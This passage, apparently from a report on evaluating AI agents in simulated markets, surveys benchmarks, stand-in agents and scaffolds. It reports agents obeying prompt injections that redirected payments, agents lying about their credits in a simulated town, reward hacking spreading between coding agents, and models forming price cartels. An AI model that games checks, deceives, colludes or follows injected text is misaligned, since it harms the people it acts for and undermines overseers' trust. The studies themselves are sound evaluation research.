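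Melting Pot gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. It therefore tests both cases. In visitor mode, a few of the tested agents join a larger group of stand-ins, which often shows whether they can learn the group's customs. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, and the test is whether they keep cooperating when a few stand-ins are present.

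Another mode uses only copies of one agent, to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way. D's agents would do badly in this mode. If all 5,000 stranded guests had an agent that reserves three rooms, the first 1,000 agents would take all 3,000 free rooms.

Testing agents with unfamiliar stand-ins revealed weaknesses that had not shown up in training. In two of the games, agents trained on a shared group reward did about as well in training as agents trained on their own reward, but the group-reward agents scored closer to random play with the stand-ins. They had learned only how to cooperate, so uncooperative stand-ins could exploit them.

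*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 worlds and 250 test scenarios. It also let players have different roles, with different information and actions, as buyers and sellers do. The learning agents in these games used no language and are now of historical interest, but later tests of language-model agents kept the protocol.

### Building a set

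The designer begins with roles. A hotel test needs sellers and rival buyers, and perhaps a payment service that sometimes fails.

Each role then needs agents that behave differently. Melting Pot trained each stand-in with rewards for a chosen behaviour, then used 10 to 30 trial games to reject any that didn't show it. One stand-in helps to clean a shared river only if others are cleaning it. With language models, a designer can write the behaviour into a prompt. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini agreeable, extraverted and neurotic personalities, intended to produce partners that readily hand over work, take the initiative or wait cautiously, respectively. The trial games are still necessary, because a prompt may change how an agent talks without changing what it does.

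A large set of stand-in agents can contain little variety. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) generates many candidate partners, works out the best response to each, and keeps a selection whose best responses differ. Suppose one hotel agent is polite and another is curt, but both accept any offer above $100. The best response to both is to offer just over $100, so the set needs only one of them. A hotel agent that sells to whoever commits first also belongs in the set, because the best response to it is to commit quickly instead of bargaining.

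Some stand-ins should also adapt to the agent they face, because tests that use only non-adaptive stand-ins can miss failures. *NestRL* (2026) tested an agent running on GPT-6.1 with several kinds of teammate. The agent succeeded every time with teammates that didn't adapt, 89 per cent of the time with adaptive teammates of equal ability, and only 33 per cent of the time with adaptive teammates of differing abilities.

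The designer then publishes part of the set, holds the rest back, and fixes the version of every model, prompt and setting. If *s*(*a*, *j*) is agent *a*'s score against stand-in *j*, and *v*ⱼ is the weight given to that stand-in, the report should include two figures:

average = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ × *s*(*a*, *j*)

worst = minⱼ *s*(*a*, *j*)

The weights are a guess at how common each behaviour is in the real market. The worst score doesn't require that guess, but it depends heavily on whether the designer included one very awkward counterparty. It also requires many runs, because the lowest of 20 noisy scores may be low only by chance.

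### The Concordia contest

A contest in late 2024 applied this protocol to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents. Entrants wrote only the scaffold. Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small model from Google, so that richer teams couldn't win by buying a better one.

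The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to strike for higher wages, negotiated an alliance between villages and competed in a reality show. Another language model acted as game master and determined the result of each action. During development, entrants could submit an agent once a day and see its score on published scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents with unfamiliar stand-ins in 14 held-back scenarios.

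The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. If a scenario required persuasion, negotiation or coordination, each requirement lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several participants reported much higher scores during development, which suggests they had tuned their agents to the published scenarios.

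The top five entries and the baseline then played one another. The entry that had ranked first against the stand-ins came last of the six on Elo, a rating based on pairwise results, although three other ranking methods put it fourth. The winner had ranked fourth against the stand-ins. The stand-ins were therefore a poor guide to which leading agent would do best against its actual rivals. However, the first-placed agent had led the eventual winner by only 24 Elo points, which on the usual scale means beating it about 53 per cent of the time. In the final, it trailed the winner by 128 points.

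Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, so the low scores are weak evidence about current models. But stronger models still have trouble with unfamiliar partners. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. Without an agreed code, Bob can't know what the light means, so Alice should let him see the animal, which guarantees the pair a net 5 points.

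Instead, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Gemini did well when paired with itself, so a company that tested its agent only with copies of itself would have missed the problem. Newer models are not consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol paid for certainty far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 paid more often when they reasoned for longer. Translating the game into German also changed how some models played. A set of stand-ins should therefore use several model families and, for a travel market, several languages.

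### One agent, seven simulated customers

Many agent benchmarks already use stand-ins, but these play customers rather than other companies' agents. In the τ-bench family, a language model receives private instructions, such as to get a faulty phone fixed or return an order, and talks to a customer-service agent. A program then checks whether the company's database ended up as it should.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, September 2026) measured how much the choice of simulated customer matters. It ran the same GPT-5.5 agent on 375 tasks in telecoms, airlines, retail and banking, repeating every task with each of seven models as the customer.

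They also graded the customers. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria based on the customer's instructions. A second model checked the criteria, and Opus then marked the conversations against them. The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the customer met every criterion that applied. This standard is strict, since a customer that met each of six criteria 97 per cent of the time, independently, would score only 83 per cent (0.97⁶).

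| Simulated customer | Cost per conversation (US cents) | User Fidelity Score (%) | Agent's success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.58 | 86.4 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 31B | 1.75 | 84.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.41 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| Gemma 26B | 1.47 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.63 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 2.49 | 61.2 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.44 | 59.9 | 64.4 |

The same agent's average success ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent, a difference of 15.2 points. In retail the range was almost 30 points. Some of this variation is chance, because each task ran only once with each customer. On the 50 airline tasks, chance could move a score near 80 per cent by up to 11 points either way, but it affects the average over all the tasks much less.

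More expensive models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Sonnet 4.6 cost over ten times as much as Gemma 31B and followed its instructions less closely. At these prices, 20,000 test conversations would cost $350 with Gemma 31B and about $3,700 with Sonnet.

An agent's success doesn't show that the customer followed its instructions. The customer broke them in 24.4 per cent of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. Most often, customers volunteered information too early, for example by giving a name and phone number before the agent had asked. This hardly changed the success rate, but it saved the agent about one tool call in successful conversations, which made the test easier than the instructions intended.

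The User Fidelity Score measures whether the simulated customer followed its script, not whether it behaved like a real person, which is a narrower meaning of fidelity than elsewhere in this subject. The score also misses some failures. In 54 telecoms conversations the customer failed to take a required action, but 23 of them passed every criterion.

### What a certificate would mean

Suppose a regulator certifies any customer-service agent that succeeds at least 75 per cent of the time. The GPT-5.5 agent would pass with three of the seven simulated customers. A company allowed to choose the simulated customer could pick Qwen3.6, with which the agent passes even though Qwen3.6 breaches its own instructions in well over a third of conversations.

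Setting a minimum fidelity for the stand-ins would rule out Qwen3.6, but the verdict would still depend on which stand-in was used. With the two highest-fidelity customers, the agent scored 79.6 and 73.7 per cent, one above the pass mark and one below. So a certificate should specify each stand-in's model, prompts and settings, and give the range of scores as well as the verdict. Current practice is looser. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training a language model, notes that published results on one τ-bench version came from different simulated customers, and that some reports don't say which.

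The regulator would also need a good way to check the stand-ins. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work or abandoning the original goal. Evaluation methods from four earlier studies detected six, six, five and none of these faults. All four missed simulated users that favoured one agent, the fault most likely to corrupt a certificate. The team's own method detected all ten, but they had also chosen the faults.

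Zhou and colleagues compare simulated users with real ones in three ways: whether both produce the same ranking of agents, whether the simulated users as a group behave like the real ones, and whether each simulated user sticks to the goals and character of the person it represents. None of the six simulators was best on all three. The simulator that best reproduced the ranking was not the one that behaved most like people, so the right stand-in depends on the purpose of the test.

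### Two sets with opposite winners

Different stand-ins reward different habits, so a test with one stand-in may not show a buyer which agent to choose. The buyer could still use the test to compare agents if the stand-in lowered every agent's score by the same amount. Suppose two booking agents each try to place 100 guests within budget. The patient agent asks for a discount and waits for an answer, while the quick agent accepts the first room that fits.

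| Stand-in hotel agent | Patient agent | Quick agent |
|---|---|---|
| Haggler: lowers its price when asked | 95 | 70 |
| Fixed price: never bargains | 80 | 80 |
| First come: sells to whoever commits first | 40 | 85 |

Two organisations run their tests correctly but get opposite results because they publish different sets of stand-in agents. With the haggler and the fixed-price hotel, the patient agent beats the quick agent by 87.5 to 75. With the fixed-price and first-come hotels, the quick agent wins by 82.5 to 60.

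If hagglers make up a share *h* of the market and first-come hotels a share *f*, the patient agent's average lead is 25*h* − 45*f*. It is better only if there are more than 1.8 times as many hagglers as first-come hotels, and neither test can show whether there are. A tester should therefore publish the score against each stand-in, so that readers can weight the scores for their own market. On a quiet week with 60 per cent hagglers and 10 per cent first-come hotels, the patient agent would average 85 and the quick one 74.5. The share of hagglers would be much lower in a rush, when hardly any hotel needs to haggle.

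Real rankings have reversed in this way. *Rufus-Air* compares four models, using three versions of Claude Sonnet to play the customer. On retail tasks, INTELLECT-3 beat GLM-4.5-Air by 11.4 points when Sonnet 4 played the customer and lost by 5 points when Sonnet 5 did. On telecoms tasks, the order of the four models never changed.

Other tests also found mostly stable rankings. In *OccuBench* (2026), where a language model simulates the whole working environment, two capable simulators ranked 24 of 28 pairs of agents the same way, and the other four pairs had similar scores. *EIBench* (2026), a test of emotional support, used Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as simulated users. Each model scored higher when it was also the simulated user than when the other model was. With those two models excluded, the two simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Stand-ins can probably identify large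 differences between agents, but they are unreliable when agents have similar scores, and none should be used to evaluate an agent that runs on the same model.

### Tuning to the published set

Developers who can practise against a set of stand-in agents will learn the agents' habits, even unintentionally. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, examined a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams competed on 51 held-back scenarios. The winner reportedly used hand-written rules tailored to particular games. Top entries also tended to score well on tasks that did not require cooperation, the ability the contest was supposed to measure. Holding back the stand-ins was not enough to prevent tailoring, because entrants still knew the games.

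Language-model agents can learn a stand-in's habits during training. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained two copies of a small model on retail tasks, one with gpt-oss-20b as the customer and one with the larger gpt-oss-120b. Partway through training, each copy outscored the other with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. The study was exploratory, with one training run per copy, and the result depended on when training stopped.

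A hidden set of stand-ins helps to detect tuning to the published set. Suppose an agent scores 88 against the published stand-ins and 74 against the hidden ones. The hidden set may be harder, so the organiser also runs an old agent that nobody tuned, which scores 80 against the published set and 75 against the hidden one. The first agent drops by 14 points and the old one by 5, so tuning may explain about 9 points of the first agent's drop.

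Hiding stand-ins prevents outsiders from inspecting them and developers from running the whole test alone. Developers also learn something about the hidden set from each conversation. A limit on submissions, like Concordia's one a day during development, slows this learning, but the organiser eventually has to publish the hidden stand-ins and write new ones.

### Ageing and missing strategies

Results from a fixed set of stand-in agents can be compared from year to year, but the market the set represents changes. A stand-in that runs on a hosted model also becomes unavailable when the provider withdraws the model. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download and keep them. Gemma 31B's high fidelity score suggests that open-weight models can follow a script well enough to serve as stand-ins.

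Regularly renewing the set keeps it closer to current agents, but can raise scores even when the tested models haven't improved. In the *Rufus-Air* comparison, all four models got their highest scores in every domain when Sonnet 5 played the customer. A benchmark that replaced Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5 would have recorded a gain of 23.7 points for GLM-4.5-Air in retail, without any change to that model. To avoid this, the organiser can run several unchanged agents against both the old and new sets and publish the difference in their scores.

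Renewing the set can't supply a strategy that nobody has thought of. If every rival buyer in the set reserves one room, repeated runs won't show what D's habit of reserving three does in a rush. Concordia's organisers relied less on their own imagination by having the best entries play one another, and those entries could join the next published set. *ZSC-Eval* offers another source of strategies because it generates partners automatically, though it searches only among the kinds of behaviour its designers defined.

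Real incidents may be the best source of strategies for stand-in agents. If a booking site's operators notice agents reserving three rooms each during a rush, the organiser can write a stand-in that does the same. The organiser doesn't need to know whose agents they were or obtain a substitute for any particular company's agent. The strategy will have caused harm once by then, but every developer can test against it before the next rush.

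## Rebuilding other companies' agents from their public models

A tester can match D's agent more closely than a standard stand-in would by rebuilding it around the model D uses. The tester invents a traveller for the agent to represent, then rebuilds A's, B's and C's agents the same way. Each rebuilt agent has the right model, *M*, but the tester has guessed its scaffold, instructions and user data.

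Rebuilding agents from public models is the most common way to simulate a market of agents today, because nobody else has to agree to it. The tester can read every message, repeat any run and switch to a new model as soon as it goes on sale. The main weakness is that the rebuilt agents may not behave like the real ones. How closely they match depends on how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its model.

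### Microsoft's market of restaurants

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that is open-source software from Microsoft. Assistant agents act for customers, and service agents act for restaurants or building contractors. A central server keeps the catalogue and handles payments. An agent registers with the server, asks which actions are available, and chooses among five: search, send a message, propose an order, pay, and fetch new messages. Only assistants search and pay, and only service agents propose orders.

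An assistant might search for a restaurant that serves flautas, ask several service agents about outdoor seating, receive proposals with prices, and pay for one of them. It doesn't know the prices or amenities in advance, and the restaurants don't know its budget. The customers and businesses are all invented, and each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

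They measured how well a purchase served the customer as

utility = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is the order's value to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity requested, and 0 otherwise. *P* is the price paid. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who requests outdoor seating and gets flautas for $10 at a restaurant that has it gains $22 − $10 = $12. Without the seating, the customer loses $10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases.

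With ordinary keyword search, assistants running on GPT, Claude and Gemini models did better than either choosing at random among restaurants with the right menu or choosing the cheapest of them. When the server instead gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Much of the welfare lost with keyword search therefore came from failing to find the right businesses.

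When the list of search results grew from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. According to Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account of the project, Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

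Most strikingly, assistants accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever accepted the third, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10 to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business. That multiple is rough, because published rates such as 93.3 and 6.7 per cent look like counts out of 15, and the least extreme result, for GPT-4.1 with contractors, was only 4.5-fold. But every model that completed purchases favoured the first offer, so a business in this market would gain more by replying faster than by cutting its prices.

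Bansal and colleagues suspect a deeper limitation in how language models handle choices that arrive one after another, because the habit appeared in so many models. But all of those models also ran in Microsoft's simple scaffold. If a company programmed its agent to collect five offers before paying, the habit might disappear without any change to the model.

Models differed much more when businesses tried to manipulate them. Some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors in their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, text disguised as an instruction to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the stronger of two injections. Injections often redirected all the payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models, and fake awards and reviews also swayed the small models.

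All of these findings describe one model at a time, and Bansal and colleagues don't report any market that mixed models. The server accepts agents of different kinds, but Microsoft's *Getting Started* guide has users set the model in a single settings file. Mixing models could change the results. For example, in a hotel market with few rooms, travellers whose agents are easily fooled would fill the dishonest hotel and leave better rooms for everyone else. Tests of one model at a time can't show one provider's customers benefiting in this way from the mistakes of another provider's model.

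### Five copies of a town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of population. Ten agents live in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and have over 120 tools, for actions that include voting and arson. They need energy to survive and can pass laws with a 70 per cent majority. The rules prohibit theft, violence, arson and deception, but nothing enforces them.

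The researchers ran five copies of the town for 15 days. They kept the locations, roles, rules, tools, starting resources, and weather and news schedules the same and changed only the model. Four towns used one model each. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude, and two GPT-5-mini agents.

| Model | Survivors out of ten, single-model town | Actions that broke the rules, single-model town (%) | Actions that broke the rules, mixed town (%) |
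|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Three of the ten agents survived in the mixed town. The Grok town died out in about four days amid violence. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes, but all died within a week because they didn't do what they needed to do to survive. The percentages cover only violence, theft and arson. The Claude town had none of these, but it had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when the ledger showed it had some.

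Grok agents broke rules about a tenth as often when they shared a town with other models, and Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behavior depends partly on the agents around it. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten violations. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 violations, while the third committed three. Each agent also had its own role, so some of the difference between towns may depend on which roles each model received.

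The Claude result needs even more caution. *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's first account of the study, concludes that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics" in the mixed town, but the paper records only three violations by Claude agents in 8,168 actions. The first account also reports a total of 352 crimes in that town, while the paper reports 237.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern, but they report figures from only one run of each. Ten agents in one town don't amount to ten independent tests, because a single fire or theft can affect them all. If every one of *n* runs ends the same way, the true chance of a different ending could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as

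1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The limit is 95 per cent after one run and 45 per cent after five, and it drops below 10 per cent only after 29 identical runs.

Variation between runs is a problem in this town. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt it from the released prompts and logs because the original engine isn't public. They used only Grok agents, in 79 runs across four studies. They recommend several runs per condition because runs with identical rules varied so much. In one study, a single agent whose prompt encouraged crime committed between 86 and 100 per cent of the crimes. In a town with different models, the model given such a role could look far worse than the others.

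### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides stronger evidence that agents behave differently around other agents. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and an honest agent could report the fault instead.

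When the agents worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated. In a team, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier code, with the label "accepted" on any code that had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A tester who examined these agents one at a time would have had little warning of the 94 per cent rate.

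Rejecting the cheats didn't keep other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The effect didn't last in these networks, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

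Each team and network used a single model. The first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Vaid then ran the main test on other models. One accepted cheat in the file raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17 to 58 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials, but it never cheated in them and reported the faulty test every time. Cheating might therefore spread more slowly through a network of different models, but Vaid didn't build one.

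These results also don't give a general ranking of companies. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Booking agents rarely read each other's work, so bad habits may have fewer ways to spread in a hotel market than in a team of programmers. But a booking site could let them spread by showing how many rooms other agents have reserved.

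### Markets with several models

In Vending-Bench Arena, each agent runs its own vending machine at a shared location. It has to find suppliers, negotiate purchase prices and set selling prices, according to AI Engineer's account of a talk by Andon Labs. Agents can undercut competitors or make deals with them. A tester can change which models compete and see how each does against different rivals.

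Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated year in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 emailed one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in an earlier contest that raised the price of bottled water to $3. A tester concerned about price-fixing should therefore let rebuilt agents message each other, even if their main job is booking rooms.

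The mix of agents can also change during a simulation. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) had ten simulated users choose among competing models to answer factual questions. At each step, five users asked a question and updated their preferences based on whether the answer was correct. The first 100 steps covered the same 500 questions as a conventional test.

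Qwen3 scored highest of seven models on the conventional test. In proportion to its score, it would have received 29 per cent of the questions. It actually received 58 per cent of the questions in the second half of the simulation when users could choose it from the start, but only 36 per cent when it entered halfway through. DeepSeek V3.2 received about 12 per cent in both cases. These results show why a tester shouldn't set each provider's market share from benchmark scores. The models competed for users without dealing with one another, so the experiment didn't test bargaining.

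Two other tools offer ready-made settings for experiments, though neither supplies the commercial agents. Orbit, which extends a widely used evaluation program called Inspect, lets a tester choose each agent's model and role, which agents can talk to each other, and which share memory. The tester can then add a threat, such as collusion or a compromised agent, and a defence, such as a monitor. In Terrarium, agents use a shared message board to do joint tasks such as scheduling a meeting, and the tester can make an agent malicious, interfere with messages or plant false data.

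### What a rebuilt agent lacks

A tester may even rebuild an agent with the wrong model. Hugging Face's *Beyond Static Benchmarks* describes a live competition in which some agents' reported models didn't match estimates based on their behaviour. Such estimates are uncertain, since different models can use the same strategy, but a tester can't assume that a provider's label is correct. A provider may also use a cheaper model for simple bookings and a stronger one for difficult requests. A tester who used only the stronger model would probably overestimate how well the agent bargains, since Opus agents negotiated better prices than Haiku agents in *Project Deal*. The provider might also send more requests to the cheaper model during a rush, which is when the test needs to be accurate.

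The system prompt is usually secret, and a single sentence in it can change how the agent behaves. When Vaid told agents working alone that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In the comparison group, which had an empty team file and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did. Someone who rebuilds D's agent can't know whether D's prompt contains a sentence with a similar effect on reservations.

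A rebuilt agent also lacks the product's memory. The real agent may have a record that a guest left the last hotel early because of noise, while the rebuilt agent has only the history the tester invented. Jain and colleagues found that memory can also make an agent harder to manipulate.

Missing filters can make a rebuilt agent look worse than the product. If a provider removes suspicious text from hotel descriptions before the model reads them, many of the prompt injections that captured GPT-4o's payments in Microsoft's market would never reach the model. Missing filters can also make the rebuilt agent look better, because the product's filter might wrongly block a hotel's urgent cancellation notice that the rebuilt agent would receive.

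Simulated users can also differ from real ones. Microsoft's invented customers specify everything they want at the start, but a real traveller may tell the agent to hold rooms at two hotels while a spouse decides. This takes an extra room off the market even if the agent follows its instructions perfectly.

### How much the scaffold changes

Changing only the scaffold can make a large difference to a model's score. In leaderboard results that Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in a scaffold designed for coding and 34 per cent in a general-purpose one. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison by Starace on GAIA, a test of general assistants, in which changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 28 points. On SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median range of 15.6 points for the same model across scaffolds,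 compared with 12 points for different models in the same scaffold. But the SWE-bench entries came from different teams, some of which may have put in more work.

Better-controlled comparisons found smaller effects from the scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 per cent and the task 32 per cent. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributed 81 per cent of the variation in coding agents' ability to the model, 14 per cent to the scaffold and 5 per cent to the particular pairing. It covered only ten models and ten scaffolds, so the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent.

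The two sets of percentages look very different because only the first includes differences between easy and hard tasks. To compare them, one can take the square root of the ratio between the model's share and the scaffold's, which gives the relative size of a typical effect:

√(2.7 / 0.3) = 3

√(81 / 14) ≈ 2.4

In both studies, changing the model typically mattered two to three times as much as changing the scaffold. In the first study, the scaffold's typical effect on the success rate was at most √(0.003 × 0.25) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points, where 0.25 is the largest possible variance of a result that is either success or failure. A rebuilt coding agent could therefore score close to the original if both have good general-purpose scaffolds, but its score may be very different if the original's scaffold is highly specialised.

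Booking resembles customer service more than programming, and the evidence from customer service is less reassuring. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o's score varied by up to 26.7 points between scaffolds, but that is a difference of only four tasks, and chance alone could account for about half of it. All three models did worst in ReAct, a simple scaffold that loops between reasoning and acting. Microsoft used the same general style of scaffold in its market, so commercial shopping agents may do better than its results suggest.

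Scores measure whether an agent succeeds, but someone running a stress test also needs to know how it behaves. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured how often four models followed banking conduct rules in five scaffolds. Averaged over the models, compliance ranged from 87.3 to 92.1 per cent across the scaffolds. But Qwen3.8 Flash Next complied in 93.6 per cent of cases in a scaffold with a reviewer, where it was the most compliant of the four models, and in 82.1 per cent when it had to find the policy by searching, where it was the least compliant. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's compliance hardly changed. Each figure rests on 156 cases, so the ranking is uncertain, but a tester who had tried only one scaffold would not have seen that Qwen's compliance varied.

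Comparisons between models may carry over to commercial agents better than exact rates. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the ranking of agents stable. Microsoft's finding that Sonnet 4.5 resists manipulation far better than GPT-4o is therefore more likely to hold for commercial agents than its exact figure for the advantage of the first offer. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports low agreement on website tasks, which is a reason for caution about relying on stable rankings for booking. A shortage of rooms, however, will appear with almost any scaffold.

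A tester can also treat an unknown scaffold as something to vary. Suppose the tester rebuilds D's agent three times, with scaffolds that make it reserve one, two or three rooms for each guest. If D's 500 agents act first and each reserves *r* rooms, the number of guests without a room is

4,500 − (3,000 − 500*r*) = 1,500 + 500*r*

The three versions leave 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 guests without rooms. The tester still doesn't know which version is right, but does know that D's reservation limit is worth asking about. If the number had hardly changed, the tester could have ignored that detail.

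### Many products, few models

Agents are easier to rebuild when many of them share a model. Most prominent agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so access to those three model families is enough to get their underlying models. It is harder to learn which version each product uses and how much of the market runs on each version.

The same concentration makes simultaneous failures more likely. Suppose a change to a booking site has a 5 per cent chance of stopping all agents built on any given model. If A, B, C and D use four models that fail independently, the chance that all four providers' agents fail is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If they all use the same model, the chance is one in 20. The average share of agents that fail is 5 per cent in both cases, so a test that reports only averages would not show the difference.

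Different scaffolds reduce this risk, but it isn't clear by how much. If the estimates in *Model or Scaffold?* are right, two coding agents that share a model but not a scaffold have a correlation of about 0.81 in overall ability. But in one analysis, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimated an 84 per cent probability that which tasks an agent can solve depends more on its scaffold than on its model. Two products built on GPT might therefore have similar success rates but fail on different tasks.

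Rebuilding agents can also create correlated behavior that the real market doesn't have, because testers usually put every model in the same scaffold. If that scaffold retries every failed booking after exactly ten seconds, 5,000 agents will hit the booking site at once, and the tester may think the real market would produce the same surge. To check, the tester can run half of each provider's agents in a second scaffold written by another team. If the surge shrinks or splits in two, the scaffold probably caused it.

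## Training cheap imitations and correcting them with real runs

Rebuilt agents are expensive to run in large numbers because every decision needs at least one call to a commercial model. With 5,000 agents per run and ten calls per agent, the 1,620 runs needed to cover every combination of versions in the hotel market would take 81 million calls, or $81,000 at a tenth of a cent per call. *GenWorld* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 200,000 simulated residents making a decision every 15 minutes would need 19.2 million calls per day.

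An imitation avoids most of these calls, because a small model or a rule predicts what the real agent would do.

### Making an imitation

Suppose a tester wants to imitate D's booking agent. The tester first lists the facts that might affect a reservation, such as the price of the cheapest room, the minutes since the cancellation and the number of failed requests. The next step is to put D's agent, or a rebuilt version of it, in a few thousand situations that combine these facts differently, and record how many rooms it reserves each time. If D shares its logs, they can supply some of these examples. The tester then fits a formula such as

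P(reserves extra rooms) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃))

where the *x*'s are the facts, and fitting means choosing *a* and the *b*'s so that the formula gives a high probability to what the agent actually did. From then on, each decision takes one small calculation and a random draw.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, made imitations of this kind with two to twelve fitted numbers. One set imitates the households in EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language models decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Three thousand decisions from a DeepSeek model cost $0.44. With fewer than four facts about each situation, the imitation missed its accuracy target no matter how many decisions Itkin bought, but with four facts, one or two thousand decisions were enough. A tester with a small budget should therefore make sure the imitation has the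 right facts before paying for more examples.

In *GenWorld*, a language model answers each type of question many times in advance, and a table stores how often it chose each option. The simulated residents then draw their actions from the table.

In *Staged Semantic Distillation*, Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on one recorded run of TwinMarket, a simulated stock market with 200 agents. That run covered 102 trading days and took 203,100 language model calls and about 93 minutes. The network trained in under half an hour on one consumer graphics card, and it can simulate the same period in about two minutes without calling a language model.

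The cheapest imitation is a handwritten rule. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied agents that ask one another questions and remember the answers, while a hostile agent spreads a planted phrase. They needed 300 runs, which would have cost too much with GPT-4o-mini, so they replaced the model with a rule. Under this rule, an agent gives the stored answer if it has one and otherwise replies "I don't know". An agent that finds the planted phrase in its memory repeats it 80 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the real agents did.

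The agents' accuracy over time was nearly the same with the rule as with the model. But this task suits a rule unusually well, because the real agents' instructions were to look up a stored answer and return it. Nobody could write an equally good rule for D's agent without already knowing that it reserves three rooms in a rush.

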